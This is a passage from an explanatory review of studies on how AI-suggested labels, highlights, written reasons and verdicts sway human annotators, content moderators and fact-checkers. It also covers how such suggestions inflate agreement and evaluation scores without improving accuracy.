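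The preprint reports 410 annotators, while the abstract of the published version reports 350. The design requires exactly 350 people, since it has seven sets of 200 excerpts, with five judgments per excerpt and 20 excerpts per person. The preprint also reports that the team reassigned some annotators' tasks, and the higher number may include those annotators. Both versions report about 7,000 annotations.

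By majority vote, people working unaided chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. People who saw the proposals chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on the presentation. The gap is similar under stricter voting rules.

| Votes needed out of five | GPT-4's labels chosen unaided | GPT-4's labels chosen when shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

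People's ordinary inconsistency can't explain this, since a second unaided group should also choose about 40 percent of GPT-4's labels on average. The majorities who saw those labels approved at least two-thirds of the roughly 60 percent that the unaided majorities did not choose.

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them. People agreed unanimously most often when the suggested options were highlighted, with all five choosing 38 percent of GPT-4's labels. Highlighted suggestions are also the easiest to follow, because the reviewer doesn't have to read a line of text and then find the matching box.

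The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt unaided, 66 seconds with highlighted options and about 78 with GPT-4's labels as text. However, everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate their quality, so the extra time doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. People with suggestions rated themselves higher on understanding the task, confidence in their answers and knowledge of the community's concerns. They did not do significantly better or worse on questions testing whether they understood the task. Those questions were easy, since at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed on the answers, so they could not have revealed worse judgment on remarks like the one about Phipps.

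### A higher score for the same model

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with people's, and a common score for this is F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the people's standard also contains, with recall, the share of the standard's labels that the model found. For a single label it works out as

F1 = 2 × excerpts labeled by both ÷ (excerpts labeled by the model + excerpts labeled in the standard)

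Suppose a model applies a label to 10 excerpts, the people who make the standard apply it to 8, and 6 excerpts are in both sets. F1 is 12 ÷ 18, or .67. If those people had seen the model's labels first and accepted three more of them, the standard would have 11 excerpts, 9 of them shared with the model. F1 would then be 18 ÷ 21, or .86, even though the model's labels hadn't changed.

GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was .47 when measured against the majority labels of people who worked unaided, and .79 against those of people who had seen its labels as text. Llama's rose from .44 to .79. The parsers in the MIT experiment also scored higher on standards that reviewers had made from their output, but by about 6 points out of 100, compared with GPT-4's 32.

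| Label | GPT-4's F1 against unaided majorities | GPT-4's F1 against majorities who saw its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | .81 | .81 |
| Stress, fear and uncertainty | .67 | .88 |
| Unmet community needs | .45 | .55 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | .28 | .82 |
| Health education and support | .20 | .76 |

For "Health education and support," the F1 between GPT-4 and the unaided crowd was .20. As Schroeder and colleagues point out, a score this low is a warning that the two interpreted the label differently. A team that had only the assisted labels would have seen an F1 of .76 and missed the difference.

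Using a second model might not help much. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (an average F1 of .62) more than either agreed with unaided people, so a standard biased toward one probably inflates the other's score too.

The obvious safeguard is to collect labels from people who have not seen the model's output, but many users no longer do this. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) describes a growing habit of having a model label the data straight away and then rewriting its instructions until the results look right. In the study, 20 people used a spreadsheet tool to label the sentiment of tweets this way. After four or more rounds, only nine had made the model more accurate, measured against labels that each participant wrote at the end of the session. The participants had already been reading the model's labels by then, so even their own labels may be biased toward the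 model's.

### From 4 mentions to 19

Other projects collect labels to count them. One label in the New York codebook, "Basing decisions on data", is for speakers who say they considered research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. Among annotators who worked unaided, a majority applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, a majority applied it to 19, tying it with the wish to get back to normal. A health department would conclude from the first count that evidence played little part in people's decisions, but the second might lead it to spend money on publishing more evidence.

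The second count could be the better one. Each excerpt came with 20 boxes, so an annotator working quickly could easily miss a passing mention of a study, and the suggestion would then have been a useful reminder. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have applied a looser definition of data, which the annotators then adopted. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because its only standard is the unaided crowd. The community workers who wrote the codebook had also labeled quotes from the discussions, and their labels would have made a useful third reference.

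Collecting more votes doesn't fix a count that is off for the second reason, because if all five people adopt GPT-4's idea of data, so does the majority. Summary scores can also hide this kind of bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models used as annotators, warns that overall accuracy and average F1 can look good even when errors make estimates of how common something is consistently too high or too low.

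### Four other experiments

Four other studies tested suggested labels on similar material. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) had experts mark steps in reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis or evaluating evidence, in short texts by German university students. The students were explaining how they had diagnosed a fictional patient's illness or a fictional pupil's behavior. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) recruited 21 social science students to sort tweets by whether they supported the government's pandemic measures, opposed them, commented on them neutrally or were unrelated.

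Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to find and label the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 crowdworkers judge whether short news extracts leaned left, center or right.

| Study | Machine | Unaided control |
|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | Neural network trained on the experts' earlier labels | Two experts in each field who never saw suggestions, plus everyone's earlier unaided work |
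| Beck, Lee and colleagues | German version of the language model BERT, trained on 200 tweets | A separate group of seven students |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two of the experts when finding topics; each expert's other transcript when assigning them |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Each person's own first judgment, but no group that judged twice without AI |

Some projects have no such comparison. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, Islam and Goldwasser (2025) gave each annotator a model's labels for the moral language in posts about vaccines, with explanations, and had them tick "yes" or "no". A high share of "yes" answers could mean that the model was right or that its explanations were persuasive.

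### Policy experts and a list of topics

Choi and colleagues first had the experts list the topics in four interview transcripts. Two experts worked without GPT-4, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged them into a list of 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22, produced lists of 14 and 12, and ended with a combined list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

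All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of them were missing from GPT-4's list, including "Policing and Surveillance", which some of the experts strongly defended even though it came up in only about 6 percent of the material. A suggested label can raise or lower a count, as with the motives for vaccination, but researchers who simply adopted GPT-4's topics would not have counted policing at all. Comparison with the final list probably makes GPT-4's list look more complete than it was, since two of the four people who agreed on the final list had started from GPT-4's suggestions.

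Next, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 averaged .44 without suggestions and .72 with them. GPT-4's precision rose from 44 to 71 percent and its recall from 58 to 80 percent, which corresponds to F1 rising from about .50 to .75. This increase was almost as large as the one among the New York crowdworkers.

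The size of the effect is uncertain because only four people took part. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from .29 to .84 and another's from .60 to .62, and each comparison also involves two different transcripts. The reported significance test treats every paragraph as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The change in speed also varied widely. Excluding one expert who was interrupted, the experts averaged 96 words a minute without suggestions and 225 with them, but one went from 110 to 130 and another from 87 to 330.

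### Experts who hardly moved

Schulz and colleagues found a much smaller effect and called it negligible. Two groups of experts agreed with the model about equally before the experiment. Once one group began seeing the model's suggestions, its chance-corrected agreement with the model was about 0.1 higher than the other group's. In rounds where the team switched the suggestions off, the gap mostly disappeared for the teaching texts. A smaller gap remained for the medical texts, which suggests that the experts had picked up some of the model's labeling patterns.

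The best argument for "negligible" is that an expert with suggestions and an expert without them agreed about as often as two experts without them, so the suggestions had not moved anyone outside the normal range of expert opinion. The suggestions also seem to have saved time. Seven of the nine experts got faster with practice, but those with suggestions improved more, by 35 percent compared with 21 percent in medicine and by 20 percent compared with 11 percent in teaching.

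Expertise alone doesn't explain why seeing the machine's labels influenced the diagnosis experts so little, because it influenced the policy experts a lot. Practice is a likelier reason. The diagnosis experts had each already labeled some 250 texts unaided, whereas the policy experts were applying a list they had only just agreed on. Schulz and colleagues also told their experts to accept a suggestion only if they would have marked the same thing without it. And the model was mediocre, with an F1 of about .6, so the experts often saw that it could be wrong. They accepted 54 to 56 percent of its suggestions, and many of those they rejected had the right label but began or ended in the wrong place.

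### Students who corrected many wrong suggestions

The German tweet study has the most favorable results. Beck, Lee and colleagues scored the students on 60 tweets that four researchers had already labeled.

| Group | Agreement among students (chance-corrected) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | .48 | 71% |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | .78 | 91% |
| Suggestions from a model that kept learning from the student's own labels | .65 | 83% |

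The 20-point gain is real but is weak evidence about ordinary use. The 60 tweets were among the 200 the team had used to train the model, which probably explains why 97 percent of the fixed model's suggestions were right. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68 percent of the time. Students who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97 percent, so those who scored 91 must have rejected some correct labels. Only about two of the 60 suggestions were wrong, too few to show how well students reject wrong suggestions.

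The groups were also small, and in the first round the two assisted groups scored 90 and 84 percent even though both had suggestions from the same model. The team had removed one student from the second group for spending less than a second on each tweet and accepting almost every label. Removing that student may have been sensible, but it also excluded the clearest case of someone who had stopped checking the suggestions.

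The labels the students changed are better evidence that they were thinking. The seven students with the fixed model rejected more than a quarter of its suggestions. They changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times. One such tweet joked that a Hamburg pub, the Elbschlosskeller, had taken the extraordinary measure of getting a working door lock, and the word "measures" had probably misled the model. The students also changed 101 suggestions of "support" to neutral or unrelated, and 88 suggestions of "comment" to support or opposition.

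Participants accepted 73 percent of suggestions in the first round and 72 percent in the second, so they did not grow more trusting with time. If they accepted about nine in ten suggestions on the 60 scored tweets, they accepted roughly 65 percent on the rest, close to the share the model tended to get right. But the other tweets had no reference labels. Some accepted suggestions may have been wrong and some rejected ones right, so we don't know how many of the model's errors participants failed to correct.

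The suggestions probably changed the counts as well. The table gives the share of tweets with each label.

| | Unrelated | Neutral comment | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided students | 40.1% | 34.6% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Students with the fixed model | 32.7% | 41.5% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Researchers (200 tweets) | 26.5% | 44.5% | 21.5% | 7.5% |

Students who saw the model's labels used "unrelated" less and "comment" more than the unaided students did. This shift could be bias from copying the model, whose most common mistake was to call unrelated tweets comments. But the model had learned from labels by the researchers who wrote the guidelines, and those researchers also used "unrelated" less and "comment" more than the unaided students did. The assisted students may instead have been learning what the guidelines meant. Beck, Lee and colleagues favor this second explanation.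 They found that models trained on the assisted students' labels matched the researchers' labels better than models trained on the unaided students' labels.

### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

In most of these studies, people who saw suggestions agreed with one another more, but people who follow the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong.

Suppose a label does not fit an excerpt, and each unaided person has a 40 percent chance of choosing it anyway. Two people will give the same answer 52 percent of the time (both wrong in 16 percent of cases and both right in 36 percent). If the machine suggests the label and each person's chance of choosing it rises to 90 percent, they will agree 82 percent of the time. The suggestion raises agreement by 30 percentage points but also more than doubles the share of wrong answers.

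The news study comes close to showing this with real people. Participants judged each extract alone, then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and judged again. Chance-corrected agreement among them rose from .18 to .28, but the share of their judgments that matched the reference labels stayed at 47 percent. When GPT-4o's label matched the reference, that share rose from 68 to 76 percent, and when it didn't, the share fell from 26 to 18 percent. GPT-4o matched the reference about half the time, so the gains and losses canceled out. Participants' confidence rose equally whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the reference.

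The reference label for each article is, by convention, the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to its publisher, but a conservative outlet can run a neutral story. Two trained researchers independently labeled the 60 extracts; one matched the reference on 90 percent of them and the other on 82 percent. Some of the changes away from the reference label may therefore have been reasonable.

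Participants changed only 51 of 372 judgments, perhaps because they had already committed themselves, but 42 of those changes were to GPT-4o's label and only three were away from it. Rereading alone might have changed some judgments, but it would hardly have favored GPT-4o's label so heavily. People who saw a three-point explanation changed 20 percent of their judgments, compared with 8 percent for those who saw a single sentence. The two versions sometimes came with different labels, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those extracts.

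A project can check whether higher agreement reflects better labels by comparing people who saw suggestions with people who didn't. If suggestions make reviewers more accurate, those reviewers should also agree more with competent people who worked unaided. This did not happen among the teaching experts that Schulz and colleagues studied. In the three rounds where two experts saw suggestions from a common model, those two agreed with each other at .76 to .80, while the two without suggestions agreed at .66 to .73. Agreement between the groups was .67 to .73, no higher than between the unaided experts. In a later round, each assisted expert saw suggestions from a separate model trained on that expert's own past labels, and agreement between the two fell to .72.

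## Experiments on toxic and hateful posts

A program that checks posts for abuse can show a reviewer a verdict, highlights and a written reason. The verdict is a label such as "hateful", or a score. The highlights mark the words that seem to make the post abusive. The written reason explains in a sentence or two what is wrong with the post, or why it is harmless. For the comment under the football report, "Send them all back where they came from," the verdict might be "hateful", the highlights might cover "them" and "back where they came from", and the reason might read "implies that foreigners do not belong here".

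A reviewer can check that reason against the post by asking whether "them" means foreigners. A verdict alone gives the reviewer nothing to check, and highlights show which words to look at but not what the problem is. In practice the three overlap, because few people would write that a comment implies foreigners do not belong unless they thought it hateful. A study that shows the reason without the verdict can therefore still reveal the verdict.

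### Verdicts and highlights on Wikipedia comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested verdicts and highlights separately and together. They had 54 crowdworkers rate each of 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then sorted the comments into four bands by the share of raters who called them toxic, from "small minority" (under 25 percent) to "large majority" (over 75 percent). Another 480 people guessed which band a comment was in, so the correct answer was the first group's opinion.

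A neural network trained on similar comments produced the machine's label, which was also a band. The team deliberately included many comments that the network got wrong, so it was right on only 37.5 percent of the comments selected, compared with 86 percent of an ordinary sample. Participants read that the network was "not entirely reliable" and earned five cents for each correct guess.

| Shown with the comment | Right band | Band too low | Band too high | Same band as the network |
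|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% |
| Verdict | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| Verdict and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% |

The paper calls the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. Its figures for them must be shares of all judgments, because they and the share of right answers add up to 100 percent. Usually, the false negative rate is a share of the toxic comments and the false positive rate is a share of the harmless ones.

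Seeing the network's verdict raised people's agreement with it by ten points. People became more accurate on comments the network got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by two points, which was not statistically significant. The verdict alone did not significantly change false negatives or false positives either. When people rejected the network's verdict, they were as likely to reject a right one as a wrong one.

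People also took longer when they saw the network's verdict, at 11.9 seconds per comment compared with 10.2 without it. If they had followed the network only to save effort, they should have been faster. Carton and colleagues think people spent the extra time reconciling the verdict with their own opinion.

When people saw the network's highlights without its verdict, false negatives rose from 27.6 to 35.3 percent and false positives fell from 17.9 to 13.3 percent. Both changes were significant. The network highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and people probably paid less attention to unmarked text. Highlights alone did not make people agree with the network more, so people do not seem to have used them to work out its verdicts.

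Adding highlights to the verdict eliminated the extra time people had taken but did not help them spot the network's mistakes. With highlights, people questioned "toxic" verdicts more often and "harmless" verdicts less often, and overall accuracy stayed the same. Highlights based on a simple list of offensive words worked about as well as those generated by the network.

The experiment was large enough to detect a change in accuracy of about five points, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also used verdicts that were wrong five times in eight, and people might follow more accurate verdicts more closely.

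In a later study of highlights, *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 283 people checked 12 tweets for anti-Asian hate. Everyone knew that a classifier had flagged all 12, but only six were hateful according to the reference labels. People who saw highlights reported less distress than people who saw only the tweets, which may matter more to moderators than a small change in accuracy. But no group judged unflagged tweets, so the study can't measure the effect of the classifier's verdict or show how many of the false alarms people would have accepted without it.

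### Reasons written by experts and by GPT-3.5

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested how written reasons affect people's judgments of posts. The study used ten easy posts and 20 hard ones, of which ten were toxic posts that a classifier had missed and ten were harmless posts that it had flagged. The hard toxic posts mostly contained no slurs. One said that something was too heavy for the person addressed and asked for a boy to carry it. Many of the hard harmless posts were full of swearing. The correct answers came from an existing dataset, and at least two of the researchers had to agree that each hard post had a clear label.

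None of the 454 participants saw a verdict. One group saw only the posts. A second also saw reasons written by the researchers, who count as the experts here, and a third saw the posts with reasons from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For a toxic post, the reason named the group the post targeted and the stereotype it implied. For a harmless one, the reason might read "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

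The expert-written reasons raised accuracy by 7.2 points on hard toxic posts and 7.7 points on hard harmless ones. People who saw them still got only 64.1 percent of the hard toxic posts right, although every reason was correct and anyone who followed them all would have scored 100 percent. Some participants may have understood the stereotype but not thought it worth a warning. The reference labels also reflect the researchers' definition of toxicity, and more liberal participants agreed with them more often.

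GPT-3.5's reasons helped less than expert-written ones. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.4 points on hard toxic posts, but its other figures suggest no gain. People who saw expert-written reasons scored 64.1 percent, a gain of 7.2 points, which implies that the unaided group scored 56.9 percent. People who saw GPT-3.5's reasons scored 56.4 percent. On hard harmless posts, the same calculation shows a gain of about five points from GPT-3.5's reasons.

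GPT-3.5's main problem was that it often missed the stereotype. Its reasons were correct for nine of the ten hard harmless posts but only six of the ten hard toxic ones. When it explained one toxic post as harmless, 39.8 percent of people judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no reason, so overreliance lowered accuracy by about 16 points. On another post, which demeaned transgender people, GPT-3.5's reason raised accuracy by 20.5 points, slightly more than the expert-written one did. The small average gain therefore seems to combine large gains and large losses on individual posts.

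A fourth group of participants saw only the name of the group that GPT-3.5 labeled as the post's target. The name was only one or two words long, but it added about four seconds to a median time of 10.6 seconds, nearly as much as a full reason did. Of these participants, 56 percent found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 percent of those who saw full reasons, and accuracy did not improve.

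Naming only the group could mislead people because a post can mention a group without attacking it. One of the harmless posts was a joke: "Fellas we gotta invade Iran for feminism and gay rights." A reviewer who sees "gay people" beside it knows that the machine has identified a target, but not what the insult is supposed to be. The reviewer may invent one, or decide after some thought that there is none. With a full reason, the reviewer can see what the supposed insult is and reject that claim.

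### The same tweet with opposite reasons

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 give reasons why each of 100 tweets was hateful and reasons why it was not. The reasons began with the verdict, as in "This tweet is hateful because". About 2,400 people, in separate rounds, rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5. People in the first round saw no reasons. The table gives the average ratings, grouped by the tweets' labels in an existing dataset.

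| Shown with the tweet | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Reason for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Reason for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Ratings after the two one-sided reasons differed by 0.91 points for harmless tweets and 0.37 for hateful ones. GPT-3 argued both sides of every tweet, so differences between the tweets cannot explain these gaps. The harmless tweets started near the middle of the scale, where ratings have more room to move in either direction. By contrast, longer, step-by-step reasons for "hateful" raised the ratings of hateful tweets by 0.43 points but had little effect on harmless ones.

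The paper also reports that the reasons caused people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets. That figure probably overstates the effect, and the average ratings are better evidence. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three people who saw a reason disagreed with the majority of three others who had not. Two groups of three would disagree on some tweets even if neither saw a reason, especially since the dataset's original annotators had disagreed on half of these tweets.

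People can also write persuasive reasons. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, took 795 tweets that a dataset labeled as implicitly hateful and asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT about each. It did not find hate in 159. Crowdworkers then rated those 159 on a scale from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). Their ratings averaged −0.41 with the tweet alone, −0.52 with ChatGPT's reason and +0.29 with a human-written statement of what the tweet implied. The human-written statements therefore moved the average by 0.70 and ChatGPT's reasons moved it by 0.11, though ChatGPT had less room to persuade because most people already agreed with it that the tweets were not hateful. Huang and colleagues consider the human-written statements less convincing because their average is closer to zero, but that comparison ignores how far each explanation moved the ratings.

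Showing both reasons together left the average ratings almost unchanged. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They had 450 people report illegal posts through a mock social media reporting form. Participants had to pick the provision of German criminal law that each post broke, such as the one on hate speech. One group saw a single provision suggested by a language-model assistant, with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third worked unaided. Each assisted participant received correct help on one illegal post and deliberately wrong help on another.

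When the help was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion. People decided faster with the single suggestion when it was right, but the justifications they wrote for their reports were no better than unaided ones, and sometimes worse. Because the suggestion always came with a reason, the results don't separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the reason.

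### Labels that are not verdicts

A machine's label can change how offensive people judge a text to be, even when the label is about something else, such as dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw which dialect "our AI system thinks" the tweet is in, for example African American English. A third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table covers the tweets the system classed as African American English.

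| Shown with the tweet | "Yes, could offend someone" | "Yes, offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

In the average ratings, which count "maybe" as half a "yes", all these drops are significant except the effect of dialect on whether people themselves were offended.

The team wanted to correct an existing bias. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent. A classifier that the team trained on a popular dataset misclassified 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. Crowdworkers who saw only the text had labeled that dataset. A classifier that learned a bias from unaided people will look accurate when other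 unaided people check it, so unaided judgments are not a neutral standard here.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the dialect label. Both groups that saw extra information also read that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The race group's examples included sentences by Black speakers already marked as not toxic. People may have been following these instructions and using the dialect label only to decide when the instructions applied. The posts also had no correct ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower ratings were better.

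The same information could have the opposite effect on other people. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling annotators about an author can feed their prejudices. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2022 in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so naming the dialect might raise their toxicity ratings.

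Background notes can have an even larger effect. In *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), three people from outside Korea judged 12 translated Korean comments, first alone and then with notes that GPT-4o had written from web searches. The notes explained references and slang but contained no verdict on whether a comment was offensive. Such a note might explain that "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who served Japan's colonial rule, so that a call to "root out" collaborators sounds less alarming. Accuracy, measured against native speakers' labels, rose from 22 to 61 percent, or from about 8 to 22 correct answers out of 36. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few answers and the participants had already seen each comment once.

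### Professional moderators

Almost all the participants in the studies described so far were crowdworkers or students. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

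The team used explanations from a human-made dataset because the best available model was too unreliable, and planted mistakes to imitate a machine. In each set, a tenth of the posts were harmless, and in the two sets with explanations, these posts came with false ones. Another tenth were hateful but had wrong explanations.

Tagged words saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the average 18.14 seconds. Showing the rule saved no time. Most moderators said they ignored the rule or looked at it only when in doubt, whereas 60 percent used the tags consistently. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, so unfamiliarity with the material may have slowed them.

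Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on harmless posts with false explanations. The result on those posts is the most encouraging one for label-first review of hate speech, because moderators who accepted the explanations would have made mistakes. Their experience may have protected them, and in a survey they stressed that they still had to read the whole post. However, the paper reports only that the change in accuracy was not significant, not how large it was. The control condition also contained a suggestion, because every post, with or without an explanation, appeared under a line saying that someone had reported it as potentially harmful.

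### Only one test of a bare verdict

| Study | What people saw | Control without it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | Verdict, highlights or both | Yes | Opinions of 54 crowdworkers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Verdict, alone or with an explanation | None without the verdict | Labels two students agreed on |
| Zhang and colleagues | Targeted group or written reason | Yes | Dataset labels checked by the researchers |
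| Wang, Hee and colleagues | Verdict with written reason | Yes | Dataset labels; "misclassified" means changed from unaided |
| Huang and colleagues | Written reason | Yes | None for the 159 disputed tweets |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Legal category with reason, or arguments for and against | Yes | Applicable provision of German law |
| Sap and colleagues | Dialect or likely race | Yes | None |
| Park and colleagues | Background notes | Same people, earlier | Native speakers' labels |
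| Calabrese and colleagues | Rule or tagged words | Yes, but all posts marked as reported | Dataset labels adapted to company policy |

Only Carton and colleagues compared people who saw just a model's verdict with people who saw no verdict. The verdict was a predicted level of public disapproval, from a neural network much weaker than today's language models. None of these studies gave one group the label "toxic" or "not toxic" from a recent model and another group no label. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), participants saw toxicity labels without reasons, but they were writing keyword rules for when to trust a model, not judging individual posts.

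*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) presents a dataset of hateful posts that combine text and images. Its annotators normally saw a model's labels and explanations. When they labeled 500 new samples without this help, chance-corrected agreement was .57 instead of .59, and the paper concludes that the model had a negligible influence. But similar agreement does not rule out an influence, because the model could have changed which labels people chose without changing how often they agreed.

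The size of the effect therefore has to be estimated from related experiments. People moved toward a poor network's verdict even though they had been warned about it and were paid for correct answers. In the New York experiment, showing GPT-4's suggested labels without reasons roughly doubled how often majorities chose those labels. Toxicity verdicts probably influence crowdworkers too, especially on borderline posts. Professionals may be harder to influence, since Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be unusually susceptible, and the Snapchat moderators coped well with false explanations.

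The errors that remain after human review will depend partly on the errors the model makes. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini matched human labels on 86.4 percent of 7,838 texts written by language models. It labeled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. If reviewers followed its verdicts, most of the errors they accepted would be false alarms, which on a platform could mean removing harmless posts. But people may not copy a machine's errors in the same proportions. Carton's network placed 22.9 percent of comments in too high a band. People who saw its verdicts did so for 16.0 percent, slightly less often than people who saw no verdict.

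## Fact-checking experiments with verdicts, explanations and evidence

Evidence from outside the text can help a person check a factual claim, but it is seldom much use in deciding whether a post is hateful. A fact-checking program can therefore supply quotations from web pages or encyclopedia articles that bear on the claim, as well as a verdict, such as "accurate", and an explanation of it. A reviewer who sees only the quotations still has to decide whether they support or contradict the claim.

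Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested three kinds of fact-checking help, separately and together, in a study released in October 2025 and revised in 2026. Suppose a chatbot, asked why some lakes are green, writes about phosphorus and nitrogen, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." A program could label the sentence accurate, explain why it is accurate, or just quote a web page about what makes algae grow.

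### One assistant in nine versions

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Crowdworkers read a user's question and the chatbot's answer, then judged whether one sentence from the answer was accurate. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was. Everyone, including the unaided control group, could search the web, so the experiment compares the assistant with ordinary checking rather than with guessing. The gold standard was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

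The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that the team had trained on people's written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The assistant's stated confidence, which was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict, was fairly well calibrated.

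The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62 percent or lower. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these and other low-confidence sentences. One group worked unaided. Each of the others saw one of nine versions of the assistant's output:

- the search results
- the search results and the evidence, meaning the quotations the assistant had picked out
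- the evidence and the reasoning
- the evidence, the reasoning and the confidence
- the verdict
- the verdict and the confidence
- the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict
- all of these with the confidence
- two full outputs without confidence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not

The output appeared above the sentence, in a box with a warning that it could be misleading. Participants whose version included a verdict therefore saw it before they recorded a judgment.

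### When the assistant was right and when it was wrong

The table shows how often people judged the 280 sentences correctly. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group.

| Shown with the sentence | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
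| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Verdict | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| The same with confidence | 84% | Lower | No significant change |
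| Two opposing outputs | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The 45 percent is calculated from the other two figures in its row and does not appear in the paper. The paper gives three different figures for unaided accuracy on these sentences (67.3, 69.3 and 71.3 percent), but only 67.3 percent is consistent with its separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

Only the version with search results and evidence significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences. It raised accuracy by eight points when the assistant was right and did not significantly lower it when the assistant was wrong. Search results alone made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from the assistant's choice of quotations. But Jain and colleagues point out that participants who saw only the search results may have ignored them.

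The version that added the assistant's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised accuracy the most when the assistant was right, by about 15 points, and lowered it the most when the assistant was wrong, by about 16 points. People agreed with around 55 percent of the wrong verdicts (undercorrection), compared with the 38.5 percent that unaided people would have agreed with. The assistant was right on only three in five of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out, as they did when crowdworkers saw GPT-4o's labels for political leaning.

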